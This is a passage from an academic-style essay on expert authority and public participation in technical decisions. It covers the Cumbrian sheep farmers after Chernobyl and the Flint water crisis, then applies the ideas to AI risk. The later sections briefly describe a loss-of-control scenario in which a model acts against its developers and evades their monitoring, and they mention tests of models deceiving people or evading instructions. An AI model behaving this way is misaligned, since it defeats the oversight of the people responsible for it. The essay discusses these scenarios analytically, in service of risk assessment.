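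Jasanoff's history starts with Vannevar Bush, the engineer and presidential adviser whose 1945 report set out what became known as America's social contract for science. The state would pay for research and leave scientists to govern themselves, and in return it would get discoveries and trained people. Scientists checked each other's work by peer review. But governments increasingly needed what Jasanoff calls regulatory science, studies that help them decide how much pollution to allow or whether a product is safe. A committee of people from several disciplines usually reviews these studies. In a 1990 study of American advisory committees, she found that this review differs greatly from the peer review of ordinary research, even where officials call both peer review.

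These committees often have to define things that nobody had needed to define before. One of her examples is the "maximally-exposed person", a hypothetical individual assessors use to estimate the harm from poisons in the air. Chemists can measure how much of a substance reaches a factory's fence, but they can't discover whether the assessment should assume an adult who passes the fence on the way to work or a child who plays beside it every day. A committee that chooses the adult will probably find the factory safer, even if the measurements are equally good in both cases. By defining the person, the committee partly decides whom the rule will protect.

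According to Jasanoff, a committee's power to settle such matters depends on its honesty and openness, on whom it represents, and on whether it answers to the courts and the public. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Jasanoff uses the title term for the culturally specific ways in which a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge. A panel such as the one Collins and his colleagues call "The Owls" could therefore have the same kinds of members in two countries and win public trust in only one.

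Collins and Evans could reply that Jasanoff has explained how experts win trust, which is different from whether they are right. A committee can get the chemistry right or wrong whether or not it is representative. Collins and Evans's argument about phrenology also applies here, since institutions' influence on what experts conclude is no reason to want more of it.

But the maximally-exposed person is a harder case for them than phrenology. An anatomist who lets local politics affect what he sees in a brain has made an error, and he can try to stop making it. A committee has to choose whom to protect before it can calculate anything, and trying harder to keep values out would only hide that choice. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) argue more generally in *No Funeral Bells* that the facts used in policy rest on earlier choices about whose experience matters, and that those facts then affect which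 issues are open to democratic debate.

### Four things to ask before an assessment

Jasanoff groups risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling as "technologies of hubris". Governments developed such methods to predict and manage, and use them even where much remains uncertain. She thinks people overestimate how complete these methods are, though she doesn't want to abolish them. Toxicologists, for example, refined their tests of single chemicals while still wrongly assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. After a plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate gas in 1984 and killed thousands, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and risk communication, but developed no new way to assess the danger of moving a technology from one industrial culture to a very different one. In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) adds that on many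 current issues there is too much uncertainty and ignorance for anyone to design an unambiguous technical solution.

She proposes complementing these methods with "technologies of humility", habits and procedures for thinking about what prediction leaves out. She suggests organising them around framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning, with a plain question for each.

The question about framing is what the project is for. Someone who believes violence is genetic, for instance, may never look for social causes that a government could address. Jasanoff says few governments have a systematic way to revise the first description of a problem.

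Vulnerability concerns who will be hurt. Assessors usually group people by physical characteristics, such as age or genetic predisposition, which tells them little about the circumstances that help a person cope. For example, two people may breathe the same polluted air, but only one may have relatives elsewhere who can take her in. Jasanoff wants people to help analyse their own vulnerability, partly because they know about such circumstances.

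Official procedures have often dealt badly with distribution, the question of who benefits. European policy-makers briefly debated a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, a review of its social and economic effects, and then dropped the idea. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which arguably had the duty to study such effects, closed in 1995.

A dispute over cotton seed shows what can happen when nobody has this job. In 1998 a small American company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a technique that would make crops produce sterile seed, so farmers could not save seed for the next year. Rumours spread that Monsanto, a much larger firm, would buy the company. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the technique the "Terminator" after the film and ran a worldwide campaign against it. Monsanto backed down, although the technique was still years from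 the market. The campaigners' main objection was that a powerful company would take something away from poor farmers, and a toxicologist could not have answered that by showing that the seed was safe to eat.

Jasanoff discusses learning, by which she means how people can come to know something. She points out that even when everyone agrees that something failed, they may disagree about the cause, and people in power may explain it differently from people they have excluded. She would like societies to compare these explanations before settling on one.

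Jasanoff doesn't think that participation is enough. The public may enter the process after officials have ruled out the alternatives, or may face a hearing that admits only arguments about risk. Openness can also make a quarrel worse. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby added a late amendment to an American spending bill, requiring public access to data from publicly funded research. His immediate aim was to get the data behind a Harvard study of fine particles in the air, which the government had used to justify a strict pollution standard. Jasanoff treats this as an example of people using participation to challenge scientific points on political grounds. Collins and Evans would probably dispute little in that passage.

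Jasanoff's four questions make a good checklist, but they leave more work for experts than the framing objection might suggest. Who will be hurt and who will benefit are mostly factual questions. A government that asked them about sterile seed would need economists who study farm incomes and people who know how small farmers get their seed. Asking a wider question usually calls for a wider range of experts. Jasanoff also expects that public engagement organised around her four points would lead to richer discussion instead of hardened positions or endless argument, but she acknowledges that the force of her proposals is untested, so this remains a hope.

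### What the objections change

Collins and Evans (2003) answered their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*. By Wynne's account, they treated the public ability he was defending as "sociality", which human beings have in general. An ability that everyone has makes nobody an expert, so it would give nobody a special place in the technical phase. Wynne replied that this would be fine if citizens had the opportunity to use the ability, but that in practice public scientific debate had displaced much of the negotiation people would have had over what mattered to them. These positions are compatible, because deciding what an issue is about may take only ordinary competence, and officials may still prevent people from using it.

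Collins and Evans later accepted part of the objection by opening political framing to every citizen, but they still left technical formulation to the experts. That concession would not satisfy Wynne, who doubts that anyone can send the political part of an issue to a separate institution. He accuses Collins and Evans of treating nuclear power as only a question of safety, on the assumption that Parliament had already settled everything else democratically. A vote on energy policy seems unlikely to settle all of that, including which safety questions regulators should ask. Wynne adds that many public concerns are about science itself, such as how far scientists have exaggerated what they can predict.

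Part of this disagreement is about what "politics" means. In *Politicizing Science*, Brown (2014) wanted colleagues in STS to discuss the conceptions of politics behind their research. Collins and Evans treat politics mainly as the expression of preferences and interests, so they see it as harmful in an experiment but useful in a parliament. Wynne also sees politics in the power to determine what other people are allowed to argue about, which a committee can exercise even when every member is sincerely trying to be neutral.

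Wynne and Jasanoff do not refute the division between technical and political questions. Wynne relies on it himself when he says that all citizens may negotiate the meaning of an issue but not the specialist knowledge. If citizens insist on discussing who controls a nuclear plant, they add a question to the agenda, and engineers are still the people to ask about the reactor. The objection does change where the division falls, because it gives citizens a say at the start, in what the engineers should examine, as well as at the end.

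The example of the maximally-exposed person is a stronger objection. Collins and his colleagues leave it to experts to turn a political problem into technical questions, and this example shows that the way they do so can decide who gets protection. Citizens can't do it alone, because they may not know what can be measured. It seems best for experts to explain which definitions they can use and what each would leave out, and for somebody who answers to the public to choose between them. The experts would then do the measuring.

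Concerns about science call for a different adjustment. Whether a regulator has exaggerated its control over a technology is largely a factual question, which can be checked by comparing its past assurances with what happened. The regulator's own scientists are poor judges of this because people doubt their record, so historians or outside auditors would be better placed. This keeps the principle that experts should answer factual questions, but excludes the most obvious experts from answering this one.

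### When to stop discussing the question

Wynne's limit is clear for propositional questions, but he gives no comparable limit on discussing what an issue is about. He says that institutions should recognise different public concerns, negotiate with them, and exclude a concern only with "accountable reasons". That standard is useful for institutions, but he doesn't say how good a reason has to be or who judges it. Jasanoff wants people to ask her four questions about almost every project meant to alter society. In a later essay on truth and trust in America, she recommends more inclusive ways to frame policy questions, but again doesn't say when the framing should end.

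Collins and Evans's Problem of Extension therefore also arises over who may decide what the question is. Nobody in this dispute defends a universal right to judge claims about gravitational waves, but there could be an unlimited right to say that everyone is discussing the wrong question. People who lose an argument about facts can keep proposing new questions, and officials can do the same when the first answer embarrasses them.

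Wynne's standard could become a partial rule. The body responsible for a decision could publish a list of the concerns it has heard, say which it will leave out and why, and close the discussion by a fixed date. A court or parliament could reopen it if one of those reasons proved false. This would end the discussion without pretending that everyone was satisfied. The MMR dispute also showed that raising a new question should not change the answers to old ones.

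Delay also favors one side. A long discussion of a product's purpose helps the company if it may sell the product until somebody objects successfully, but helps the product's opponents if the company needs permission first. Whoever sets the rules for participation is therefore also deciding who loses from a delay, and should say so before the discussion begins.

### The probability of catastrophe and the right to refuse

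Suppose a government worried about advanced AI asks a panel of specialists how probable catastrophe is. It could instead have asked the public who should build such systems, for what purpose, and who may refuse them. The first question is propositional, the second is mostly political, and an answer to one would not settle the other.

Suppose the panel estimates the probability of catastrophe at one in a thousand over the next ten years. One citizen accepts the figure but opposes the technology because she doesn't want a few companies to decide how millions of other people work. Another thinks the panel is far too optimistic but wants the systems built anyway, because he is ill and hopes they will speed up the search for a treatment. Better information about the probability might not change either person's mind. If the government treats all opposition as fear of catastrophe, it will probably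 respond to the first citizen by explaining the figure again. She would be right to feel that nobody had listened, and the officials might conclude that she doesn't understand statistics. Wynne described this same sequence for GM crops.

The panel's question is partly political because somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. A definition based only on deaths would leave out a future in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control of their governments. The choice of definition, like the choice of the maximally-exposed person, determines what the specialists will calculate. They can help by explaining which outcomes they know how to estimate, but their knowledge of computers doesn't entitle them to decide which losses matter.

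The probability also depends on what people do. A system built slowly by one cautious organisation may be much less dangerous than the same kind of system built by several companies in a race. A single figure for "AI" has to assume who builds it and under what rules, which were supposed to be part of the public question. The panel could give more useful answers if the government first described a few policies it might adopt and asked for an estimate under each.

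The question about refusal has factual parts. A setting that switches off the chatbot on a phone, like a label on GM food, lets people choose for themselves. It doesn't help a person whose employer requires everyone to use the chatbot, or a town that doesn't want its hospital to depend on one. Labour economists can estimate what it would cost a worker to refuse, and security specialists can assess whether a country that bans a system at home would still be exposed to attacks from abroad. Citizens and their representatives should decide whether people should have to bear those consequences.

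The framing objection gives people grounds to add questions and to challenge a definition that leaves out something they value. But even those who care mainly about ownership and purpose can't use it to dismiss talk of catastrophe as a distraction, because changing the subject doesn't make a system any less likely to kill a large number of people.

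## Deciding who has relevant expertise

Once a government has chosen its questions, it has to find people who can answer them. Collins and Evans judge expertise by experience and distinguish several kinds of expertise. They took the two basic kinds from their own work as sociologists who study scientists.

A sociologist who has learned to discuss physics well with physicists has interactional expertise, but she can't repair their detector or improve their calculations. Those tasks require the physicists' contributory expertise, which means enough skill to do the work of a field and add to it.

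Other scholars had used the phrase "lay expertise" for the knowledge of people such as the Cumbrian sheep farmers. Collins and Evans reject it as an oxymoron, because a layman is by definition not an expert. If non-experts can have expertise, perhaps anybody can be an expert, which leads to the Problem of Extension. The farmers belonged to a small group with skills that most people lack, so Collins and Evans call them experts without certificates. They don't count skills that everyone has as expertise, or experience that teaches nothing difficult. Spending thousands of mornings lying in bed, for example, doesn't make someone an expert at it, because anyone else could do it equally well at the first attempt.

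The word "lay" can still be useful if it describes a person's position and implies nothing about skill. A 2025 philosophy paper, *the epistemic grounds for lay interference in the conduct of science*, applies "lay science" to scientific activity that people carry out, but not as members of a scientific institution. By that definition, a farmer who does lay science could also be an expert. The word is confusing when readers can't tell whether it means that a person lacks a certificate or lacks skill.

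### Managers, translators and judges of character

The head of a large scientific project can't have contributory expertise in every field that the project needs. In Collins's study of gravitational-wave research, one scientist complained that after two years the project manager still didn't really know what it meant to detect the waves. A manager disagreed, saying that the technical side of running such a project was "actually more technical and more sophisticated" than laboratory work. Collins and Evans think a good manager has done skilled work in a related science and so knows from experience what it takes to make a contribution. A visiting sociologist lacks this knowledge, even if both can talk equally well about the detector. They call it referred expertise, by analogy with referred pain, such as pain in the leg caused by a back injury.

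Referred expertise is easy to abuse because almost any scientist can claim it about almost any science. In 2016, Collins and colleagues narrowed the concept by adding that anyone who applies technical skill from one field to another also needs interactional expertise in the new field.

Translation is the ability to explain one group's knowledge to another. A translator needs interactional expertise in both fields and some of the skill of a teacher, journalist or novelist, which Collins and Evans admit is hard to describe.

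People can also assess a claim by looking at the person who makes it, which Collins and Evans call discrimination. They may ask whether the speaker seems honest, has been wrong before, contradicts himself, or stands to gain. Nearly everyone can do some of this. Most reasonably well-informed people know, for example, that scientists tried cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion in simple equipment at ordinary temperatures, and found that it didn't work. Few of them could check an experiment, but they learned from the news that mainstream scientists had stopped taking the idea seriously. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field, knew far more about it than they did and went on believing in it, so people had to ignore his credentials to reach the accepted answer.

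This everyday judgement is unreliable when the news it draws on is misleading. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) say in *Virtual diversity* that during the MMR dispute the media preferred stories that "balanced" the scientific evidence with parents' claims, and a reader who relied on them would have thought the scientists were more divided than they were.

Local discrimination comes from long dealings with a particular institution. The sheep farmers had developed it through their experience with the Sellafield nuclear plant, and it affected how they interpreted everything officials told them after Chernobyl.

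### Cumbria after Chernobyl

Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, uses in-depth interviews with the farmers to tell their story. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident out of the air and onto the British uplands. Scientists and political leaders said the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Scientists assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended it indefinitely.

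More than 4,000 British farms were restricted at that time. In Cumbria the number fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne published his paper.

A three-week ban would have cost the hill farmers little, because few of their lambs would be ready for sale before late August. An indefinite ban could ruin them, since they have to sell most of their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the grass in the valleys runs out. The government then let them sell marked, contaminated lambs, provided nobody slaughtered the animals until their caesium levels had fallen. Prices for marked sheep collapsed, and lowland farmers bought them, waited for the contamination to fall, and made large profits. Scientists meanwhile advised the hill farmers to hold on to their lambs because levels would soon drop. The levels stayed high, and farmers who followed this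 advice missed the period for claiming compensation.

The scientists had used a model based on alkaline clay soils. Such clay binds caesium chemically, so plants can't take it up, and sheep would eat the fallout only once. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up, the sheep ate it with the new grass, and the cycle repeated. The mistake became apparent only over the next two years.

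Nothing in Wynne's account suggests the farmers knew about the chemistry of peat. Some ecologists later told him that they had known about it and had warned the government, but that its advisers thought too much like physicists to listen. Wynne treats the question of who knew what as extremely complex. If the ecologists were right, though, the most damaging error in the affair came from consulting the wrong certified scientists, and consulting the farmers would not have prevented it.

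The farmers did know about sheep and grass. Scientists tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce the amount the sheep took in. They spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots of fell and compared the sheep there with sheep on untreated land. The farmers said hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given.

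Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures. One farmer said this land would "be reduced to a desert in days", and the damage would have carried over into the next year's breeding. Another farmer recalled that an official had mentioned straw as feed, but the farmer had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it.

The farmers were less well placed to judge where the caesium had come from. Many suspected Sellafield, because the farms that stayed under restriction formed a crescent close to the site, and a reactor there had burned for days in 1957 and spread caesium and iodine over much the same hills. Scientists tested this by measuring the ratio between two forms of caesium, which shows how old a deposit is because the two decay at different speeds. The ratio was about ten to one in a typical sample from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh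 fallout from Chernobyl. At public meetings the scientists said the test showed that Sellafield was not the source. It later emerged that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The farmers were right to doubt that the answer was so simple, but this doesn't confirm everything they suspected. One of them thought that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had been contaminating the fells it hit ever since the plant opened. Wynne finds the idea reasonable, because scientists recognised that low cloud could deposit radioactive material directly on hillsides, but it still had to be tested with measurements. When the farmers asked the Ministry of Agriculture for readings taken on the fell tops before Chernobyl, it sent them figures from after the accident, and then some from the lowland coast.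 They concluded that the ministry either was hiding the data or had never collected any.

### Two groups of experts, or a conflict over identity?

Collins and Evans see the Cumbrian case as a meeting between two groups of experts, scientists with certificates and sheep farmers without them. The farmers' knowledge was as specialised as the scientists', and they had kept sheep on mildly radioactive grassland since the nuclear site opened soon after the Second World War. The case therefore doesn't show that scientific expertise is widespread among the general public.

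Wynne also calls the farmers specialists, so he would agree with much of this. But he thinks it leaves out why they became so angry and why they doubted the scientists about everything else. In his view, people respond to scientific advice partly according to how the people giving it treat them. The farmers saw themselves as skilled people who adapt to weather, markets and land that they can't control. Officials spoke to them with great certainty and treated their farms as interchangeable. As one farmer put it, "They think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe." The new rules also required notices, tests and paperwork for decisions that farmers had always made informally, which took away some of their control over their work.

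The farmers made two inconsistent accusations against the scientists. Many said that the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last and had conspired with the government to hide it. They also accused the scientists of arrogance, which implied that the scientists hadn't known and wouldn't admit it. Wynne thinks it is a mistake to look for consistency here, because both accusations expressed the same sense of threat. That may explain the anger well, but anyone trying to put things right needs to know which accusation is true, because officials who lied call for a different remedy from scientists who used the wrong soil model.

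The two readings would lead to different reforms. On Collins and Evans's reading, the ministry had left out a group of experts, so it needed to ask the farmers about sheep before designing its experiments. Wynne would also have scientists openly admit the limits of their knowledge and let people outside their profession criticise it, choosing those critics according to where the knowledge will be used. Asking about the sheep would have saved the bentonite trial, but it would not have addressed the authorities' continuing failure to release papers on the 1957 fire. Collins and Evans's reading is therefore more useful for deciding whom officials should consult, while Wynne's better explains why people might not believe the result.

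Wynne's version relies heavily on what the farmers said, which weakens it as evidence. In 2025 Collins and colleagues pointed out that he had earlier described farmers who hosted ministry scientists and learned from them, without giving the scientists' side. They accuse him of tending to "represent clients". The soil error and the failed trial don't depend on whose side he took, but his description of the scientists as unable to reflect on their own position might have been different if he had interviewed them too.

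### Whose job is it to learn?

The scientists and the farmers each had part of the knowledge that the government needed. Collins and Evans put forward four theses about how people can combine such knowledge:

1. Two groups can combine their contributory expertise even if only one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field.
2. In that case, only the group with the interactional expertise can take responsibility for combining the two.
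3. Someone with enough interactional expertise should represent the other group, to make sure that the combination is done with integrity.
4. A translator must have interactional expertise in each of the fields involved, although this alone does not make a person a good translator.

Under these theses, the scientists in Cumbria needed to learn about hill farming, but the farmers did not need to study radiochemistry. Collins and Evans suggest that a Greenpeace scientist, or someone like Wynne, might have put the farmers' case in words the scientists would have found harder to dismiss. But a Greenpeace scientist would also have been campaigning, and Collins and Evans would prefer intermediaries who only translate. They admit that hoping for such people is somewhat naive.

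AIDS activists in San Francisco objected to double-blind trials of new treatments, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. At first, medical researchers did not recognise that the activists had anything to offer. The activists themselves learned the language of the science and enough about its methods to propose workable alternatives, and some of the scientists they had opposed eventually congratulated them. Researchers changed how they designed and ran trials, and activists took on official roles in medical research.

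The sociologist Steven Epstein, who documented the campaign, gives the main credit to political activism. Collins and colleagues accept that protest may have made scientists take the activists seriously, but doubt that it would have changed the trials if the activists had been unable to propose something better. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right, because the activists protested and studied at the same time. The case does show that outsiders can learn a science well enough to join in. Collins and colleagues think this is rare and describe these activists as well educated. A hill farmer with a flock to look after would be unlikely to have the time or the wish to learn radioecology that well. Some people would also say that scientists accepted the activists only after the activists had taken on the manner, and perhaps the opinions, of scientists.

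Scientists have sometimes welcomed uncertified experts without asking them to learn any science. When parapsychologists claimed to have found paranormal effects, and when Jacques Benveniste claimed that water could keep a memory of substances no longer in it, scientists invited stage magicians to help investigate. Collins and Evans find this reasonable where there might be fraud, because magicians know how people cheat and most scientists don't. They also see a less flattering explanation, that magicians let scientists reject strange claims quickly and publicly without the slow work of testing them. It may be relevant that the magicians helped scientists dismiss claims they already disliked, while the farmers told scientists that their experiment would fail.

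Real expertise can also be lopsided. People who live near a proposed quarry know what it would do to their surroundings, and Collins and Evans count this knowledge as expertise. But they may know little about how the stone would benefit the rest of the region. A planner who consulted only these residents would hear an accurate account of the harm but little about the benefits, even if none of them had a political motive.

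### Testing whether someone has learned the language

All of this assumes that a person can learn to make good judgements about work that she can't do. Collins and his colleagues propose to test for this with an imitation game, similar to the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass as a person. In their game, someone from outside a group tries to pass as a member by answering questions, and a fluent and demanding interrogator compares the answers with those of a real member. An outsider who passes has interactional expertise.

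The game also shows whether a collection of people is a group with its own language, which it is if outsiders find it hard to pass as members and can fail. By this test, Collins and colleagues expect parents and people who calculate the shapes of gravitational waves to count as groups, but not people who wear shoelaces. They also use the game for social research. Their broadest claim is that, in principle, any human being can learn to understand the experience of any group that talks about it. In the 2024 article they offer this partly as a prediction, saying that properly designed games "ought to reveal" such possibilities.

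A pass shows that someone can talk like a member. Collins and colleagues make the stronger claim that fluent talk brings enough understanding to make sound judgements. But an outsider might repeat what members usually say and still go wrong when something unusual happens, so a pass proves more if the interrogator asks about new and difficult cases. A good question for a supposed expert on hill sheep would be how fences would affect a bentonite trial, because no one could answer it by reciting phrases.

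Everyday life provides some indirect evidence that understanding doesn't always require practice. Sports coaches improve players who are better at the game than they are. Most criminologists have committed no crimes. Doctors treat rare illnesses that they have never had and may have learned about largely through conversation with patients and other doctors. People on any complicated project have to coordinate with colleagues whose work they couldn't do. These examples don't show that language alone is enough, since a doctor has also examined patients and a coach has usually played.

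Some critics believe that understanding depends on having a particular body or on living through particular events. Collins and colleagues reply that biology does not limit what a person can learn to understand, even though it may limit what she can do. But they set demanding conditions. The group must have a rich language for the experience, its members must be willing to let the learner join their social life, and the learner must have the means to stay for a long time.

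The category's boundary is also unclear. Peer reviewers and members of scientific committees work mainly by reading and discussing, which suggests interactional expertise, yet they also contribute to science. In 2016 Collins and colleagues admitted that they had not solved this problem, but thought it caused little trouble in practice. Plaisance and Kennedy had proposed loosening the definition so that it could support ordinary citizens who want to take part in technical decisions. Collins and colleagues refused, because almost anybody could then claim interactional expertise, and the Problem of Extension would return. They seem right, since citizens can share useful knowledge without claiming to be fluent in the science.

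### Virtual diversity

If scientists can learn what other people know, they might be able to bring that knowledge into a technical debate on those people's behalf. Collins and colleagues call this virtual diversity and want it to become a norm of science. Scientists would have a duty to look for people with relevant experience, learn enough from them to understand it, and include it in their own work.

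Their main argument is that recruiting scientists from a wider range of backgrounds will seldom bring the relevant experience to a particular technical question, because the numbers are too small. Even if sheep farming became a prestigious occupation and farming families entered science in proportion to their numbers, few scientists would come from those families, and the chance that one would belong to the small team studying caesium on the fells would be close to zero. In their view, wider recruitment is still worthwhile as a matter of justice.

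The article allows exceptions where a very large group has the missing experience. Early primatologists were men who concentrated on aggression and other stereotypically male behaviour in species where males tend to dominate. Women who entered the field studied other species and paid more attention to females, and the science improved. Women are about half of any population, so recruiting more of them was likely to bring in the missing viewpoint. Recruiting from the wider population would not reliably bring in the experience of a group as small as sheep farmers.

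In Siribinha, a fishing village in north-eastern Brazil, researchers spent a long time learning how local fishers classified species and what they knew about them. The fishers knew when the fish spawned there, which showed that the official fishing restrictions came at the wrong time of year. They didn't have to become scientists to contribute this knowledge, and correcting the dates helped both them and conservation.

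Collins and colleagues recognise that people could do this badly. A researcher might have a few superficial conversations, believe she understands a community, and claim to speak for it. They call this "virtual diversity lite", and accept that the idea will remind people of colonial outsiders who told local inhabitants how to live.

### The Flint objection and the reply

In 2025 the journal *Social Studies of Science* published four critical comments on the proposal, along with a reply. Shobita Parthasarathy wrote about Flint, Michigan, which had switched its water supply to the Flint River. Marc Edwards, an engineer who specialised in lead in drinking water, concluded that the river water had leached lead from the pipes and caused residents' health problems. His work led the city to return to its earlier supply. Parthasarathy argued that Edwards was the kind of translator the proposal calls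 for but had still failed the residents, because his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other dangers, such as Legionnaires' disease.

Collins and colleagues answered that Edwards could not have been the translator they had in mind, because a better one would have dealt with all the residents' complaints. They called Flint a glass half full because a scientist had solved one part of the problem and shown how others might solve the rest. They also questioned whether Parthasarathy had separated residents with relevant expertise from those who only had a stake in the outcome.

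The first part of this answer is weak. If every scientist who misses something turns out not to have been practising virtual diversity, no failure can count against the idea. It needs a test that people can apply before the results come in. Before deciding which problems to study, a scientist in Edwards's position could list everything residents had reported and ask them whether the list was complete. In a case like Flint, this might have drawn attention to illnesses that lead could not explain.

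The distinction between expertise and stake is more convincing. Residents could report what was happening in their homes, but whether lead had permanently disabled a large number of the city's children was a question about a whole population. Edwards, Siddhartha Roy and Hernan Gomez later argued that it had not. According to Heterodox Academy's *The Well-Intended Perversion of Science Following the Flint Water Crisis* (2025), they presented an analysis in which the average child in Flint never had more lead in the blood than the average child in the rest of Michigan. This is an advocacy group's account of one side's case at a conference session, and an average can hide badly exposed children. Even so, talking to residents could not settle the question, any more than talking to parents could in the MMR dispute.

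Parthasarathy's alternative is to involve people directly. In *Science* she has since argued that better communication won't fix public distrust, because the distrust comes from how researchers innovate and whose expertise they use. Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science* (2026) reports that she wants American university scientists to ground their work in communities. *Flint community science leadership* describes a similar, long-running partnership in Flint, where residents and researchers together produce knowledge about the crisis and how people responded to it. Residents with the time and will to take part can correct a scientist's understanding of their problems as the work proceeds, which a single translator can't guarantee.

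Parthasarathy also complained that virtual diversity would erase the emotion and urgency with which affected people usually speak. Collins and colleagues see setting emotional commitment aside as part of what makes something science. That is a good rule for deciding what caused an illness but a poor one for deciding what to investigate first, because frightened people in a hurry may be reporting an ongoing harm.

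According to Collins and colleagues, Banu Subramaniam objected that science's association with colonial oppression would put the public off. They answered that science has to cool historical commitments along with emotional ones. They overlook a practical difficulty that their own conditions create. A scientist can learn a community's language only if its members will talk to her, and people who remember how earlier researchers treated them may refuse, however detached she is.

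In *Can democracy save children's lives?* (Laurent, 2025), Brice Laurent calls the proposal "dualist" because it separates questions of knowledge from questions of politics, and says it needs radical reworking to include legitimacy. For instance, a ministry scientist might spend a year with the farmers and describe their knowledge perfectly, but they could still reject her report because they had never agreed that she should speak for them. Collins and colleagues replied that science and politics can be hard to separate yet distinct, like oil and water in an emulsion. Their reply supports the distinction but doesn't show that an accurate report is enough to win people's trust, which was the part of the proposal Laurent wanted to change.

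Charles Thorpe made the same point with the Cumbrian case, citing the farmers' long history of mistrust and alienation. Collins and colleagues praised his comment for its grasp of their ideas, but were uneasy about taking this history from Wynne. If it was accurate, they regretted the overbearing behaviour that had caused it, and thought serious engagement by scientists could help, though it would not repair the relationship between science and society as a whole.

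Collins and Evans's older idea of a representative could partly answer this objection. If the farmers had chosen their own translator and been able to dismiss her for misrepresenting them, they would have had some control over how other people used their knowledge. The ministry could not then have picked a friendly scientist and announced that it had consulted the farmers. It would still have had to check the translator's claims about caesium in the soil, because her right to speak for the farmers would not have made those claims correct.

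## Who has relevant expertise on AI risk

The Cumbrian dispute involved two groups of experts who needed each other's knowledge. A question about AI risk can involve a dozen groups, some of whom earn their living from the product being judged. The table applies Collins and Evans's test of relevant experience to the people who most often claim a say. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment researchers study whether models act as their developers intend, and red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

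| Claimant | Can help settle | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who train frontier models | What a new model can do, and how quickly models are improving | Whether hospitals, courts or armies can cope with it |
| Alignment researchers | Whether a model deceives people or evades its instructions in tests | Whether a very different future model will do the same |
| Independent evaluators | Whether a company's evidence supports its claims about safety | What the company's unseen records contain |
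| Security specialists | Whether a model can break into a given network, and what would stop it | Whether a model will try to without a human attacker |
| Biologists | Which steps in making a pathogen defeat beginners, and whether a model's advice would help | How many people want to make one |
| Forecasters | How to combine scattered evidence into a probability | What a test would find if somebody ran it |
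| Economists | What automation does to jobs, wages and prices | Whether the gains justify the losses |
| Social scientists | How organisations treat warnings, and why people distrust them | Whether a filter works |
| Red-teamers | Which attacks get past a safeguard | How often criminals will use them |
| Content moderators | How people disguise harmful requests, and which rules fail in use | How much speech a society should allow |
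| Open-source maintainers | What automated code and bug reports do to a volunteer project | Whether a company's unreleased model is safe |
| Workers managed by algorithms | What the software does when its data are wrong, and whether anyone answers an appeal | How common the problem is across the economy |

People in the last four rows may have no certificate for what they know, but to count as experts they must have learned something difficult from experience. A courier who has worked out which refusals make the software send him fewer jobs may know something its engineers don't. If he knows only that his pay has fallen, he has a grievance and a citizen's right to press it, but he can't teach the engineers much about the software.

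Most practical questions need people from more than one row. A biologist who has grown viruses knows where beginners go wrong but may be bad at getting useful advice out of a chatbot, while a red-teamer may get the advice but be unable to tell whether it would work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has divided the review of its August 2026 risk report by area of expertise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research and published its verdict in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

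### Is there a core-set for catastrophe?

Some narrow questions about AI, such as whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, have a recognisable core-set. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about eleven weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements, but its members had the same data and could hear each other's objections, much as physicists do when they argue over a detector.

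It is hard to find one group with expertise on "catastrophe from AI" as a whole. For loss of control to end in disaster, a model has to be capable of serious harm, it has to act against its developers' intentions, their monitoring has to miss this, and people outside the company have to fail to stop it in time. Evaluators study the first condition, alignment researchers the second and monitoring engineers the third, while the fourth depends on security specialists and officials.

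Suppose each group puts the chance of its own step at one in ten, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance that all four steps happen is then one in ten thousand. If the alignment researchers should have said one in two, the correct figure is one in two thousand, and the other groups could not notice the mistake. The steps also affect each other, since a model capable of serious harm may be good at hiding from a monitor. The monitoring engineers therefore need to know what kind of model the evaluators have in mind.

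Somebody who can talk with all these groups has to put their answers together. People who have spent years on the whole argument know its weak points, and a government should want their help. But none of them has seen such a catastrophe, so experience has not corrected their overall judgement the way failed experiments correct a physicist's. That judgement is a synthesis of other people's expertise, and calling it the finding of a core-set would give it too much authority.

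### Do AI researchers know the risk arguments?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to test the common assumption that anyone who works on AI must know the arguments about its dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Around two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 per cent worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about the engineers who train frontier models.

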